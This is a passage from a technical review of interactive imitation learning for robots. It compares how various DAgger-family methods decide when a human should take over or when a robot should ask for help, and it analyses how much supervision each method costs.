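Takeovers are harder still on a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. The operator wears motion-capture equipment and has to match the robot's posture before taking control, and even skilled operators hesitate or pull the hand back at first. *ROVE* (2026) divides each episode into the robot's own attempt, an adaptation stage in which the operator gets used to the robot's position, and the recovery. Every step carries a penalty of 1, and a failed attempt carries a penalty of 500. The method also applies the 500 penalty at the end of the adaptation stage, so that everything up to that point is valued as a failure and only the recovery as worth imitating. The policy then learns to favour the actions with the best estimated outcomes, whether they came from the human or the robot.

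Over three rounds of this, success rose from 45 to 80 per cent at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent at putting bread in a toaster. HG-DAgger, trained on the same kind of episodes, did worse on both tasks than the policy trained on demonstrations alone, and it often moved hesitantly. The evidence for where to place the penalty is weaker. Moving it to the start of the takeover cut success from 65 to 50 per cent with other settings equal, but that is a difference of three successes in 20 trials.

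In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) return to supervised learning and retrain the policy while the robot works. The system labels each block of 50 actions as human or policy, drops blocks that contain both, and gives the policy the label as an input. At test time the label is always "human". This lets the policy learn from its own actions without treating them as equal to a person's. It trains only on successful episodes.

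When inserting a screwdriver bit, the robot completed 80 per cent of the task's stages on average, compared with 67.5 per cent when it trained only on the human blocks and 65 per cent when it used both kinds without labels. Retraining during the session made little difference. When Gu and colleagues collected all the data before training, the robot completed at most two fewer of 20 attempts on any of four tasks. Mandlekar and colleagues had earlier found something similar, with one large batch of takeovers working about as well as three rounds on threading and about 7 percentage points worse on coffee. A person can therefore probably give most of their corrections in one session.

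### The cost of watching

Gu and colleagues also report that successful episodes of the bit-insertion task lasted 21.6 minutes in total, with the human in control for 48 seconds (3.69 per cent). Someone had to watch for the remaining 21 minutes or so, ready to take over, even as human control became less frequent during the session. These figures leave out failed episodes and the time spent resetting the robot.

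Robotics papers usually measure human effort by the number of steps under human control, which leaves out the time spent watching the robot. By this measure, Q-OIL saved almost 30 per cent on a real robot. The supervisor did less work but spent no less time supervising. Comparisons between takeovers and demonstrations also leave out watching time. Mandlekar and colleagues matched the number of human actions, but only the person doing takeovers also has to watch the robot while it succeeds.

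An expert watches a language agent by reading each turn. At the earlier illustrative rate of 0.2 minutes a turn, a 40-turn run takes eight minutes to follow, even if nothing goes wrong. If one run in four needs a takeover, the expert reads for an average of 32 minutes per takeover. But the expert already knows the run's history by then, so the handover is quick.

People's habit of waiting for a stall could be a problem here too. In a case like the yamllint run, a supervisor who waits until progress has visibly stopped would step in many turns after the learner left the right file. The correction would show how to recover from a long, fruitless search, but HG-DAgger wouldn't teach the learner how to avoid one. Spencer and colleagues' penalties reach back only a fixed number of steps, 15 in their experiments. RLIF's penalties can reach further back, but it needs many runs to identify which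 early action caused the problem.

A supervisor's silence is also hard to interpret. Suppose a learner makes ten mistakes and a tired supervisor notices six. HG-DAgger trains on the six corrections and ignores the other four mistakes. Spencer and colleagues' method also trains on the six corrections, but it marks the four missed mistakes as good enough. Weighted cloning copies those four with a low weight, and RLIF gives them a reward of 0, the same as a good action. Methods that infer more from silence depend more on the supervisor's attention. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that supervision requires alertness and that their approach works when the expert is consistent. Gu and colleagues keep only successful episodes, which removes some missed mistakes but not those from which the robot recovered.

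Human gating still has the advantage that a person can recognise a mistake the learner makes with complete confidence, and no one has to build an uncertainty estimate first. It suits short tasks where trouble is easy to see and the supervisor would be present anyway, as with a safety driver. Kelly and colleagues themselves rule it out where people cannot quickly recognise danger and react. *Robot Learning on the Job* lists the mental burden of monitoring as an unsolved problem and suggests that the robot should detect its own errors.

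## How can a robot detect that it needs help?

In a learner-gated scheme nobody watches the robot, so it has to decide when to ask for help without knowing what the expert would do. False alarms waste the expert's time, and missed mistakes lower coverage. The methods differ mainly in which proxy for a mistake they measure, and each proxy fails in different cases.

### Predicting disagreement

In SafeDAgger, the learner and the expert count as disagreeing in state s if

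‖π(s) − π*(s)‖² > τ,

where π(s) is the learner's action, π*(s) is the expert's and τ is the largest difference allowed. In states the expert has already labelled, both sides are known. A second network, the safety classifier, learns from those states which ones exceed τ and then predicts the answer in new states. Its input is the set of features that the learner's own network extracts from the camera image. When the classifier predicts a large difference, the expert drives, and only those states join the training data.

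Zhang and Cho tested this in a car-racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the expert. They set τ so that the cloned learner counted as safe in about 78 per cent of the training examples. With the classifier choosing which of the two drove, even the cloned learner completed the test tracks without trouble. The expert drove only 7 per cent of the time on empty roads and 11 per cent in traffic. After three more rounds, with 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 new labels, the learner drove perfectly by itself.

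A learner trained with DAgger improved more slowly than one trained with SafeDAgger. DAgger collected up to 390,000 states a round, but Zhang and Cho trained its learner on a random sample the same size as SafeDAgger's set. The test shows that labels chosen by the gate help the learner more than the same number chosen at random, but not how many labels DAgger would need to match SafeDAgger.

A person needs warning before taking the wheel, so in one extra run Zhang and Cho trained the classifier to predict disagreement a second ahead. The results were similar.

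After the initial data, new labels come only from states that the classifier flags as unsafe, so training may not correct it when it wrongly classifies a state as safe. The fixed limit τ is also crude, because a small steering error that is harmless in the middle of a wide road can be serious next to a wall.

### Disagreement among several networks

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, make the same criticism of a fixed limit and add a second measurement. They train K networks on the same data. The networks tend to agree in states like those in the data and to diverge elsewhere, so the variance of their actions indicates how unfamiliar a state is:

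σ²(s) = (1/K) × Σ (a_k − ā)²,

where a_k is the action of network k and ā is the average. The learner acts only if σ² is below a limit χ and ā is also within τ of the expert's action.

That second condition uses the expert's real action, so the expert has to supply one at every step, as *CubeDAgger* (2025) points out. This avoids the delay of a handover but doesn't save the expert any work, so the full rule is useful mainly for making training safer. To reduce that work, later researchers keep the variance condition and either drop the comparison or predict its result with a classifier.

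Menda and colleagues tested the two conditions separately. On a simulated pendulum, they set each condition to let the learner act in the same number of states. Under the variance condition, these states were close to the labelled ones. Under the comparison with the expert, they were scattered and often dangerous, and the learner matched the expert there only by chance. On a simulated running robot, variance alone also produced a better learner for the same loss in performance during training. The experts were a control formula and a trained network. The results are reported as trade-off curves, without a count of requests.

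The method assumes that experts avoid danger, and therefore that unfamiliar states are dangerous. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails at bottlenecks, where the expert must often pass close to failure. When a robot pushes a plug into a socket, for example, its networks may have been trained on many insertions and make very similar predictions, but an error of a millimetre can still ruin the attempt.

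### When to hand control back

With a single threshold, control can switch back and forth rapidly when the measurement hovers around it. Hoque and colleagues' LazyDAgger therefore uses one threshold for calling the person and a much lower one for handing control back, which engineers call hysteresis. It uses the classifier to decide when to call. Once the person is acting, the learner can measure the difference between its proposed action and the person's instead of predicting it.

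In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2025) ran LazyDAgger in simulation with thresholds of 0.03 for calling the person and 0.003 for handing back control. Suppose the difference over seven steps is 0.028, 0.032, 0.027, 0.031, 0.020, 0.010 and 0.002. With a single threshold of 0.03, the person acts at steps 2 and 4, in separate takeovers. With both thresholds, the person keeps control from step 2 through step 7. If each takeover adds a delay of ten steps, the burden is 2 × (10 + 1) = 22 steps with one threshold and 10 + 6 = 16 with two. In this example, hysteresis reduces the burden whenever the delay is longer than four steps.

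The lower threshold can also leave the person stuck in control. If the person and the learner prefer different but equally good actions, the difference between those actions may never fall below the threshold, so the robot would not take control back.

### More than one right action

Ensembles have a similar difficulty. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and three of its five networks steer left at −0.4 while two steer right at +0.4. The variance is about 0.15, far above normal disagreement, but each network has a good plan. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) shows that this can cause missed mistakes as well as false alarms. If researchers set the threshold from the variance in the training data, cases like this one raise it, and the robot then fails to notice real trouble.

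Their solution uses the training loss of a diffusion policy, a network that produces actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. In training, the network receives an expert's action a mixed with random noise ε and has to work out what was added. In the simplest version, the loss is

L(s, a) = average of ‖ε − f(s, √α_t × a + √(1 − α_t) × ε, t)‖²,

where f is the network's prediction and α_t sets how much of the original action remains at noise level t. The average is over many random draws of ε and t.

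When the robot acts, Diff-DAgger calculates the same loss for the action the robot has just planned. A low loss means the plan resembles something an expert did in a similar state. Passing on the left and passing on the right both have a low loss, because both are in the data. In most tests, the robot called for help when the loss exceeded the 99th percentile of the training losses, usually for two checks in a row. The expert then finished the task.

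To check how well the signal predicts failure, Lee and colleagues trained each policy until it succeeded about half the time, then ran it 100 times without help. One task was to push a T-shaped block into place. In one version, a single trained network gave the demonstrations. In the other, two networks took turns, one rotating the block clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The comparison includes ThriftyDAgger, which adds an estimate of the risk of failing the task.

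| Demonstrations from | Gate | Failed runs with a request, % | Successful runs without a request, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One expert | Diff-DAgger | 83 | 92 |
| One expert | EnsembleDAgger | 100 | 11 |
| One expert | ThriftyDAgger | 100 | 2 |
| Two experts | Diff-DAgger | 100 | 52 |
| Two experts | EnsembleDAgger | 29 | 90 |
| Two experts | ThriftyDAgger | 58 | 66 |

The ensemble called for help in almost every run with one expert, but missed 71 per cent of the failures with two. Diff-DAgger also got worse with two experts, though its errors were unnecessary calls for help.

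Missed failures seem to affect training too. When every method received the same number of expert demonstrations, the final success rates on two-expert pushing from camera images were 79 per cent for Diff-DAgger, 71 for cloning and 59 for EnsembleDAgger. On the charger-plugging task, they were 84, 49 and 37 per cent. An unreliable gate can therefore be worse than no gate. Lee and colleagues suggest that a robot that doesn't notice its failure drifts far from any useful state before the expert arrives.

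They also tested a real robot arm, with a person as the expert. The arm stacked cubes in 16 of 20 attempts, compared with 12 for cloning, and loaded bread into a toaster in 19 of 20, compared with 16. Cloning was the only baseline, so these results support corrections over demonstrations but give no evidence that this gate is better than another.

A low loss also doesn't guarantee that the plan is right. If the robot mistakes the current state for a familiar one, its plan can look normal and still fail.

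### When the expert changes

These thresholds all come from past data, so if the person starts doing the task differently, the robot may confidently carry on the old way. Zhao and colleagues' ConformalDAgger updates its uncertainty estimate during the run, using whatever actions the person gives.

It draws an interval around each planned action, from a − q_lo to a + q_hi, and adjusts the widths so that the expert's action falls outside only a chosen share α of the time. Both widths follow the same rule:

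q_(t+1) = q_t + (γ_t / p_t) × (err_t − α) × obs_t.

- obs_t is 1 if the expert gave an action at step t and 0 otherwise, so without an expert action the interval stays the same.
- err_t is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside.
- γ_t is the step size.
- p_t is the probability of receiving an expert action at that step. Dividing by it makes rare labels count for more.

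For example, let α be 0.1, γ 0.01 and p 0.2. Each miss widens the interval by 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, and each hit narrows it by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. These changes cancel out when there is one miss for every nine hits. If misses become more frequent, the interval grows, and the robot asks for help once the interval is wider than a fixed threshold.

The guarantee is that the long-run miss rate approaches α, however the expert's behaviour changes. With a constant step size, the gap between the two after T steps is at most

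(B + γ/p) / (γT),

where B is the largest possible error. If B is 1 in the example above, this comes to 105/T. After 10,000 steps the miss rate is within about one percentage point of the target. After 100 steps the bound is greater than 1, so it says nothing. The attempts in Zhao and colleagues' simulation lasted at most 100 steps, and the method resets the interval at the start of each episode, which consists of two attempts. They acknowledge that the guarantee is asymptotic and real runs are short.

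Even in the long run, the guarantee covers only whether the interval contains the expert's action. It does not limit how often the robot fails or asks for help, and a very wide interval would satisfy it easily. The guarantee also depends on knowing p_t. A person watching the robot is more likely to step in when it is doing badly, so p_t would vary in ways that are hard to estimate. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming a constant 20 per cent chance of human input, and in the real-robot test the interface prompted the person at that rate.

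In a simulation, a robot arm had to place a cup at the spot preferred by a programmed expert, which changed the spot in the fifth episode. In that episode, ConformalDAgger increased the expert's share of steps from about 20 to about 60 per cent, while EnsembleDAgger stayed near 30. The miss rate peaked at 0.4 for ConformalDAgger and 1.0 for EnsembleDAgger, then settled at 0.2 and 0.4. ConformalDAgger's retrained policy also matched the expert's new behavior more closely. LazyDAgger also detected the change but used more of the expert's time. When the expert stayed the same, or only the robot's starting position changed, the methods performed about equally well.

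A person then taught a real robot arm to wipe a line off a whiteboard, first with straight strokes and later with a zigzag. After the switch to the zigzag, ConformalDAgger requested up to about 35 steps of help, while EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger requested only slightly more than before. ConformalDAgger's retrained policy also made the clearest zigzag, although this was judged by eye.

The method still needs some labels that the robot didn't request. A robot that starts out confident and receives no human actions never changes its interval, so it can't detect that the person now wants something else. In these tests, the 20 per cent of random human input made it possible to detect such a change.

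### Learning when a supervisor would step in

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, try to learn the supervisor's own gate. In their method, AIM, the expert supervises the first one or two runs and takes over when necessary. A network Q(s, a) then learns to predict whether an action would prompt a takeover. Its training loss is

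average of (Q(s, a_h) + 1)² + average of d × (Q(s, a_r) − 1)²,

where a_h is the expert's action, a_r is the learner's action in the same state, and d is 1 if they differ by more than a set amount and 0 otherwise. Q therefore moves towards −1 for the expert's actions and +1 for the learner's deviations. A further term passes these values back to earlier steps, so that Q can rise before the mistake happens. Removing this term cut success on a driving task from 82 to 57 per cent.

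The robot calls for help when Q exceeds the 95th percentile of its values over the states the learner has visited. About one in twenty stored states therefore has a Q value above the threshold, no matter how good the learner becomes. However, on a simple test road, the requests stopped after about 4,000 steps.

Cai and colleagues argue that uncertainty is a poor guide to when people intervene, and illustrate this with two simulated drives. In one, the car ahead turned suddenly and the supervisor wanted to take over, but the variance across the ensemble stayed below its threshold. In the other, a well-trained learner was handling a curve correctly, but the variance triggered a request.

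Two drives are weak evidence about people, especially since the supervisor was a trained network. The network intervened whenever its action differed enough from the learner's, so AIM learned something close to SafeDAgger's definition of disagreement. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to wait for a stall before intervening, so a gate trained on human takeovers might behave quite differently. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they did no experiments with people.

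AIM did well at deciding when to ask simulated experts for help. On the driving task, each method was limited to 2,000 steps of supervision. The expert succeeded in 84 per cent of test runs.

| Method | Success, % | Expert actions | All training steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning | 33 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| HG-DAgger | 61 | 900 | 2,000 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 60 | 2,000 | 3,600 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 58 | 2,000 | 9,500 |
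| AIM | 82 | 1,900 | 7,700 |

Cai and colleagues count watching as supervision, so HG-DAgger had fewer than half as many expert actions as AIM and about a quarter as many training steps. AIM's comparison with the other two learner-gated methods is fairer, because all three used about the same number of expert actions. In a task that required the agent to navigate several rooms, AIM succeeded in 63 per cent of runs with 400 expert actions, and ThriftyDAgger in 42 per cent with 2,000.

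Figures from different papers are much harder to compare, even when the baseline has the same name. Menda and colleagues' EnsembleDAgger checks the expert's action at every step. Lee and colleagues' version measures the variance among five diffusion policies, and Cai and colleagues' version applies a fixed limit of 0.001 to five much smaller networks. On the real arm, Zhao and colleagues sampled three plans from a single policy and added a safety classifier. The units also differ. SafeDAgger's results include the share of time the expert drives, while Diff-DAgger counts whole demonstrations and AIM counts single actions. The 59 per cent for EnsembleDAgger on block pushing and the 60 per cent on driving therefore come from different versions of the method.

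### Showing the plan first

All these methods discard the learner's planned action when they call the expert. In *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025), the robot shows the person its plan before acting. If the plan is right, the person approves it, and it becomes a training example. If it is wrong, the person supplies the right action. The person can also relabel a wrong plan with an instruction it would have satisfied. Suppose the instruction is to put the red bolt in hole 3, but the robot plans to put the yellow bolt in hole 5. The person can save the plan as a correct example of "put the yellow bolt in hole 5" and then show the right action for the red bolt.

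The answers also show how often the robot is wrong at each level of uncertainty, so the gate can aim for a chosen sensitivity. This is the share of wrong plans that the robot shows to the person, which is the coverage of the gate. A person who wants to catch nine mistakes in ten can set the target to 0.9, and the method finds the threshold:

1. It takes the most recent answers and adjusts the older uncertainty values, because uncertainty usually falls as training proceeds.
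2. It fits a logistic curve that gives the probability of a wrong plan at each level of uncertainty.
3. For steps at which the robot didn't ask, it fills in "right" or "wrong" at random, with the probabilities from the curve.
4. It finds the threshold that would have caught the chosen share of wrong plans, repeats the random filling several times and uses the median threshold.

The robot also asks at random with probability p, whatever its uncertainty. Without these requests, the method would learn nothing about mistakes the robot makes while it is confident. If the threshold catches a share s of the mistakes, the random requests catch a share p of the rest, so total coverage is s + p(1 − s). To cover 90 per cent of mistakes with p = 0.2, the threshold must catch 87.5 per cent of them.

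Luijkx and colleagues tested the gate on handwritten digits, where they knew every right answer. With a target of 0.9, it caught 89.9 per cent of the mistakes. Without step 3 it caught only 62.8 per cent, because nearly all the answers then came from uncertain cases and the method set the threshold too high. Estimating coverage only from cases where the robot asked for help can lead to the same error.

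In simulated pick-and-place tasks, a program acted as the expert and each method collected 300 demonstrations. ASkDAgger matched or outperformed SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger with far fewer actions from the expert. Its advantage was clearest with objects that the instructions had not mentioned in training. Some of those objects had been on the table as distractions, and the robot sometimes planned to pick them up by mistake, which relabelling turned into training examples.

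The saving in human time is less certain. In a real engine-assembly task with 150 demonstrations, the person took 3.7 seconds on average to approve a plan, 7.0 to give the right action and 7.5 to relabel. But the robot needed about 25 seconds to carry out each action. With other delays included, an approved plan took 37 seconds and a corrected one took 40. Approving a plan rather than correcting it therefore saves nearly half of the person's time if they can do something else while the robot moves, but very little if they have to wait.

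Luijkx and colleagues also recalculated the simulated results assuming different amounts of human effort for each kind of feedback. If approving a plan takes as much effort as supplying an action, ASkDAgger has no clear advantage in training on familiar objects. If relabelling takes as much effort too, ASkDAgger requires the most human effort to train, although it still does better on unfamiliar objects. They haven't yet measured the mental effort of checking plans. The method also requires decisions slow enough for a person to inspect, such as which bolt to pick up, so it doesn't suit continuous steering.

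### A question or a correction

A robot can be uncertain because it doesn't know what the person wants or because it can't do the task. If someone says "put the cup in a bin" and there are two bins, a short question solves the problem. If the robot keeps dropping the cup, only a correction will help. The robot can't distinguish these two cases by high variance in its actions.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, separate them by looking at the outcomes of possible actions:

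1. The robot's policy proposes ten sequences of actions.
2. A world model, which is a network trained to predict what the cameras will see next, imagines the result of each.
3. A vision-language model describes the results in words, and the system merges descriptions that mean the same thing.
4. A second vision-language model estimates how likely each description is to match the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option.
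5. The system keeps every option whose probability is above a calibrated threshold.

If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the person which is right. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over, and the takeover becomes training data.

To calibrate the threshold, Yuan and colleagues labelled the right options for 80 combinations of scene and instruction. For each case, they recorded the lowest probability the model gave to any right option, then set the threshold so that 69 of the 80 cases would keep all their right options. For a new case from the same distribution, the set then has at least an 85 per cent chance of containing all the right options. The guarantee assumes that the imagined results and their descriptions are correct. If the world model wrongly shows the cup landing in the bin, the robot will drop it without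 asking for help.

Vision-language models are often overconfident, so the system first lists what the person might mean and how likely each meaning is. Suppose someone asks the robot to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", but all ten proposed actions use the right-hand hole. A model that only compares the descriptions tends to choose that hole. If it first considers that the person may be left-handed, it gives some probability to "none of the above". The right-hand hole and "none of the above" can then both stay in the set, in which case the robot asks.

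In tests with a person supplying the corrections, the share of steps with human help was lowest for this method:

| Task | Yuan and colleagues | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cup into a bin, real arm | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Block into a hole, real arm | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Nut onto a peg, simulation | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

These figures count a question as one step of help, but a question also interrupts the person. If the interruption counts as ten more steps, as in the earlier examples, the total is 11. HG-DAgger's figures leave out the time the person spends watching. The lead over HG-DAgger on the block task is small, 0.05 against 0.06, so a different way of counting could change which method comes out ahead.

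After training on the corrections, the robot put the cup in the correct bin in 85 per cent of trials, more often than the versions trained with HG-DAgger and EnsembleDAgger. But the underlying policy takes only camera images as input, and the two baselines appear to have had no language model to choose among its actions. If so, they could not follow an instruction to use the left bin, and the difference in success is not a fair test of the gates.

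Yuan and colleagues also found that the two baselines struggled to learn from corrections without losing what the robot could already do. They suggest the corrections may have biased the policy towards one way of doing the task. A takeover prompted by an unclear instruction could easily do this. If the person moves the cup to the left bin because they want it there today, a policy that can't read the instruction learns only that cups go on the left.

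## How can requests for help be held to a fixed budget?

Most gates have a threshold in units such as action variance, so nobody can tell in advance how many requests a given setting will produce. Supervisors are more likely to know how much time they can spare. In ThriftyDAgger (Hoque et al.), the supervisor chooses α, the share of steps at which the robot may ask for help, and the robot calculates its thresholds from the states it has already visited.

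It measures novelty and risk. Novelty is ensemble variance, here among five networks. Risk is meant to catch the bottlenecks that variance misses:

risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a).

Q estimates the robot's chance of completing the task without help if it takes action a in state s. Training moves Q(s, a) towards 1 if s is a goal state, and otherwise towards

γ × Q(s′, π(s′)),

where s′ is the next state, π(s′) is the robot's next action and γ is 0.9999. The discount hardly matters: if success is certain but 100 steps away, Q should be about 0.99. The estimate does require a signal that marks success. In the main test, the robot also made ten unaided attempts every 2,000 steps to provide data for it.

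The whole procedure is:

1. The robot learns from a set of demonstrations and then makes some attempts by itself.
2. It sets the novelty threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of novelty over the states it has visited, and does the same for risk.
3. In later runs, it calls the person when either measurement is above its threshold.
4. It takes control back once its own action would be close to the person's and its risk is below the median for visited states.
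5. After each run, it retrains on the person's actions and recalculates the thresholds.

If α is 0.01 and the robot has visited 5,000 states, 50 of them lie above each threshold. Either measurement can trigger a request, so up to 100 of the 5,000 states would qualify.

### Few requests, long takeovers

In the main test, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg, and a person corrected it using a keyboard. The interactive methods all started from the same 30 demonstrations and trained for 10,000 steps, and ThriftyDAgger used α = 0.01. Each trained robot then made 100 attempts without help.

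| Method | Takeovers per successful run | Human actions per successful run | All takeovers | All new human actions | Success alone, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning | – | – | – | 1,317 | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 334 | 1,540 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 82 | 996 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 124 | 1,705 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 0.79 | 35.1 | 60 | 2,555 | 49 |
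| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 0.99 | 7.8 | 87 | 936 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 84 | 4,153 | 73 |

ThriftyDAgger kept to its budget for requests, with 84 takeovers in 10,000 steps, but the person was in control for 4,153 of those steps. The quantile rule limits how often takeovers start but has no effect on how long they last.

Takeovers lasted 49 actions on average with the risk measure and 11 without it. They were probably longer because the person could hand back control only once the robot's risk fell below the median for all visited states.

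Hoque and colleagues suggest using a different quantile for handing back control if takeovers are too long or too short. They also argue that limiting requests reduces the burden when switching takes much longer than helping. But they leave the effect of changing α to future work, so the tests cover only one budget.

### When long takeovers are cheaper

With a switching delay of L steps, the average burden of a successful run is:

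- ThriftyDAgger: 0.88L + 43.6
- SafeDAgger: 3.89L + 19.8
- LazyDAgger: 1.46L + 13.2

ThriftyDAgger needs about three fewer takeovers per run than SafeDAgger but 23.8 more human actions. It therefore reduces the person's total workload only if each switch to human control adds more work than about 8 actions. Compared with LazyDAgger, the threshold is about 52 actions. Compared with HG-DAgger, it is 38, not counting the time the person spends watching.

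These averages leave out failed runs, whose length depends mainly on the time limit. The totals for all 10,000 steps are less favourable to ThriftyDAgger. LazyDAgger had two fewer takeovers and less than a quarter as many human actions, so it placed less burden on the human whatever the delay.

In return, more of ThriftyDAgger's training runs succeeded with human help, 76 of 86 compared with 37 of 67 for LazyDAgger. Per completed task, ThriftyDAgger used 1.1 takeovers and 55 human actions, while LazyDAgger used 2.2 and 27. By that measure, ThriftyDAgger places less burden on the human if one takeover is more of a burden than 25 actions. Counting the burden per completed task might be reasonable for a warehouse whose robots do useful work while they learn, but not for a laboratory that wants only the trained robot.

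For a person correcting a language agent, L is mostly reading time. At the earlier illustrative rates, it equals about 4 actions at turn 20 and 8 at turn 40. If a language agent needed the same numbers of takeovers and actions as this robot arm, short takeovers like SafeDAgger's would take less of the person's time for nearly the whole run.

### More corrections or better ones?

ThriftyDAgger's success rate of 73 per cent is hard to interpret because some of the gain may come from extra data. Its learner received 4,153 new human actions, more than any other method in the test. That was 2.4 times as many as HG-DAgger's learner received, 4.2 times as many as LazyDAgger's, and more than three times as many as cloning's.

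The number of actions doesn't fully explain the differences in success rates. Without the novelty measure, the robot received 2,555 actions and succeeded 49 per cent of the time, while HG-DAgger reached 57 per cent with 1,705. In a simulated block-stacking task, SafeDAgger received about 2,700 new actions and succeeded in only 3 of 100 attempts, while HG-DAgger received about 2,900 and succeeded in 56. ThriftyDAgger received more than either, about 4,200, but succeeded in 52.

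The numbers were closer on a surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs using camera images. The person supplied 347 actions for ThriftyDAgger and 301 for HG-DAgger, and the trained robots succeeded in 12 and 10 of 15 attempts, respectively. Cloning, which had only the original demonstrations, never succeeded. ThriftyDAgger therefore seems to choose moments for help about as well as a person who watches throughout, though a difference of two attempts is too small to show that it chooses better.

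In the driving test by Cai and colleagues, ThriftyDAgger did no better than EnsembleDAgger when every method had the same number of expert actions.

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) ran a similar comparison on a real robot arm with a person as the expert. Each round of data collection ended once the person had supplied a fixed number of actions. This caps the time spent helping, but not the number of interruptions. The table gives success in 20 attempts, before training and after two rounds.

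| Task | Before, % | ThriftyDAgger, % | Diff-DAgger, % | Reward-DAgger, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack blocks | 65 | 55 | 70 | 80 |
| Put marker in cup | 20 | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Move bread to bowl | 35 | 50 | 30 | 45 |
| Empty a basket | 75 | 80 | 80 | 90 |

ThriftyDAgger's average rose from 49 to 53 per cent, and Reward-DAgger's rose to 64. According to Li and colleagues, ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger often asked for help in runs that were going well. However, once the person took over, they always kept control until the end of the run, so the experiment tests when ThriftyDAgger asks for help but not when it hands back control.

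Reward-DAgger also avoids training a risk estimate for each task. Instead, a general-purpose model scores the robot's progress from 0 to 1, based on the camera images and the instruction. The robot requests help if the score drops sharply over a short window or fails to rise over a window three times as long. Li and colleagues chose the settings in simulation and used them unchanged on the real arm. The drawback is that a stall has to last several seconds before the robot requests help.

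### One person and three robots

Hoque and colleagues tested how well people can do other work between requests by having ten people each supervise three simulated robots on the peg task in 350-step sessions. When no robot needed help, the participants played a memory game, turning over cards to find matching pairs. With HG-DAgger, they couldn't play because they had to watch all three robots.

| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Tasks completed | Pairs found |
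| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

ThriftyDAgger had both the fewest takeovers and the fewest human actions, so it placed the least burden on people whatever the switching delay. This result is better evidence for the method than the training test was, because the participants had a competing task and the study recorded how well they did it. They reported less frustration and mental effort with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two. SafeDAgger's constant interruptions annoyed them, and they found it hard to keep track of three robots with HG-DAgger.

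Still, the person was controlling a robot in just over half the steps. If the need for help grew in proportion to the number of robots, six robots would take up all of one person's time.

### Many robots and few people

A budget for each robot doesn't limit the load on a team, because several robots can ask for help at once. In the peg-insertion training, the person was in control for 42 per cent of the steps. At that rate, a hundred robots would keep about 42 people busy, even if switching took no time.

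Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, fix the number of people instead. All the robots share one policy and learn from one another's corrections. At each step, a priority function gives every robot a score of zero or more, and the system assigns people as follows:

1. Anyone who has just started helping a robot stays with it for a minimum time.
2. After that, they stay only if the robot still has high priority.
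3. Anyone who is free goes to the unassisted robot with the highest score.
4. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.

The paper's own priority function ranks robots that are stuck and need a physical reset first, then robots with high ensemble variance, then robots at high risk of getting stuck. But for an initial period, stuck robots get no priority, because an untrained policy would soon get stuck again and people's time is better spent on corrections that improve it.

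To compare methods, Hoque and colleagues propose the return on human effort. For N robots and M people, it is the expected value of

(M/N) × tasks completed / (1 + human time),

with human time in hundreds of steps. Suppose 100 robots with ten supervisors complete 500 tasks and use 20,000 steps of human time. The return is 0.1 × 500/201, or about 0.25. This measure counts both resets and corrections but charges nothing for switching. It can also be misleadingly high when a method asks for almost no help, as happened early in one of the tests.

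The main experiments had 100 simulated robots and ten supervisors, which were trained networks, not people. The new priority function achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the other methods. Returns were highest with ten supervisors. A single supervisor was constantly resetting robots, and increasing the number of supervisors from 25 to 50 made little difference on the two walking tasks.

A minimum takeover length of five steps gave a better return than a minimum of one step or of 20 or more. The simulation has no delay when control switches, so a real team would probably do better with somewhat longer takeovers.

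A high return during training doesn't guarantee the best trained policy. Hoque and colleagues also tested the trained policies for another 10,000 steps, with human help only for resets. When a robot hand had to turn a cube, the policy trained with randomly assigned help completed the task 7,360 times, compared with 6,033 for the new priority function and 4,296 for the fleet version of ThriftyDAgger. The random method used about as much supervisor time as the new one. Resets may explain part of the difference, since they take up supervisors' time without producing training data. On the two walking tasks, the new function did at least as well as random assignment.

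Two members of the research team then supervised four real robot arms as they pushed blocks. The new function again did best, but only by a small margin. One likely reason is that ensemble variance works poorly when several actions are equally good, which is a known weakness.

Teams with real robots have also used simpler ways of sharing people's time. In *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), a failure detector puts each request in a queue, and the next free operator takes the oldest one. This is easy to run, but a robot about to spill something has to wait behind one that is merely stuck. The detector's threshold is also based on successful runs rather than on how many operators are free, so the queue can grow when many robots fail together.

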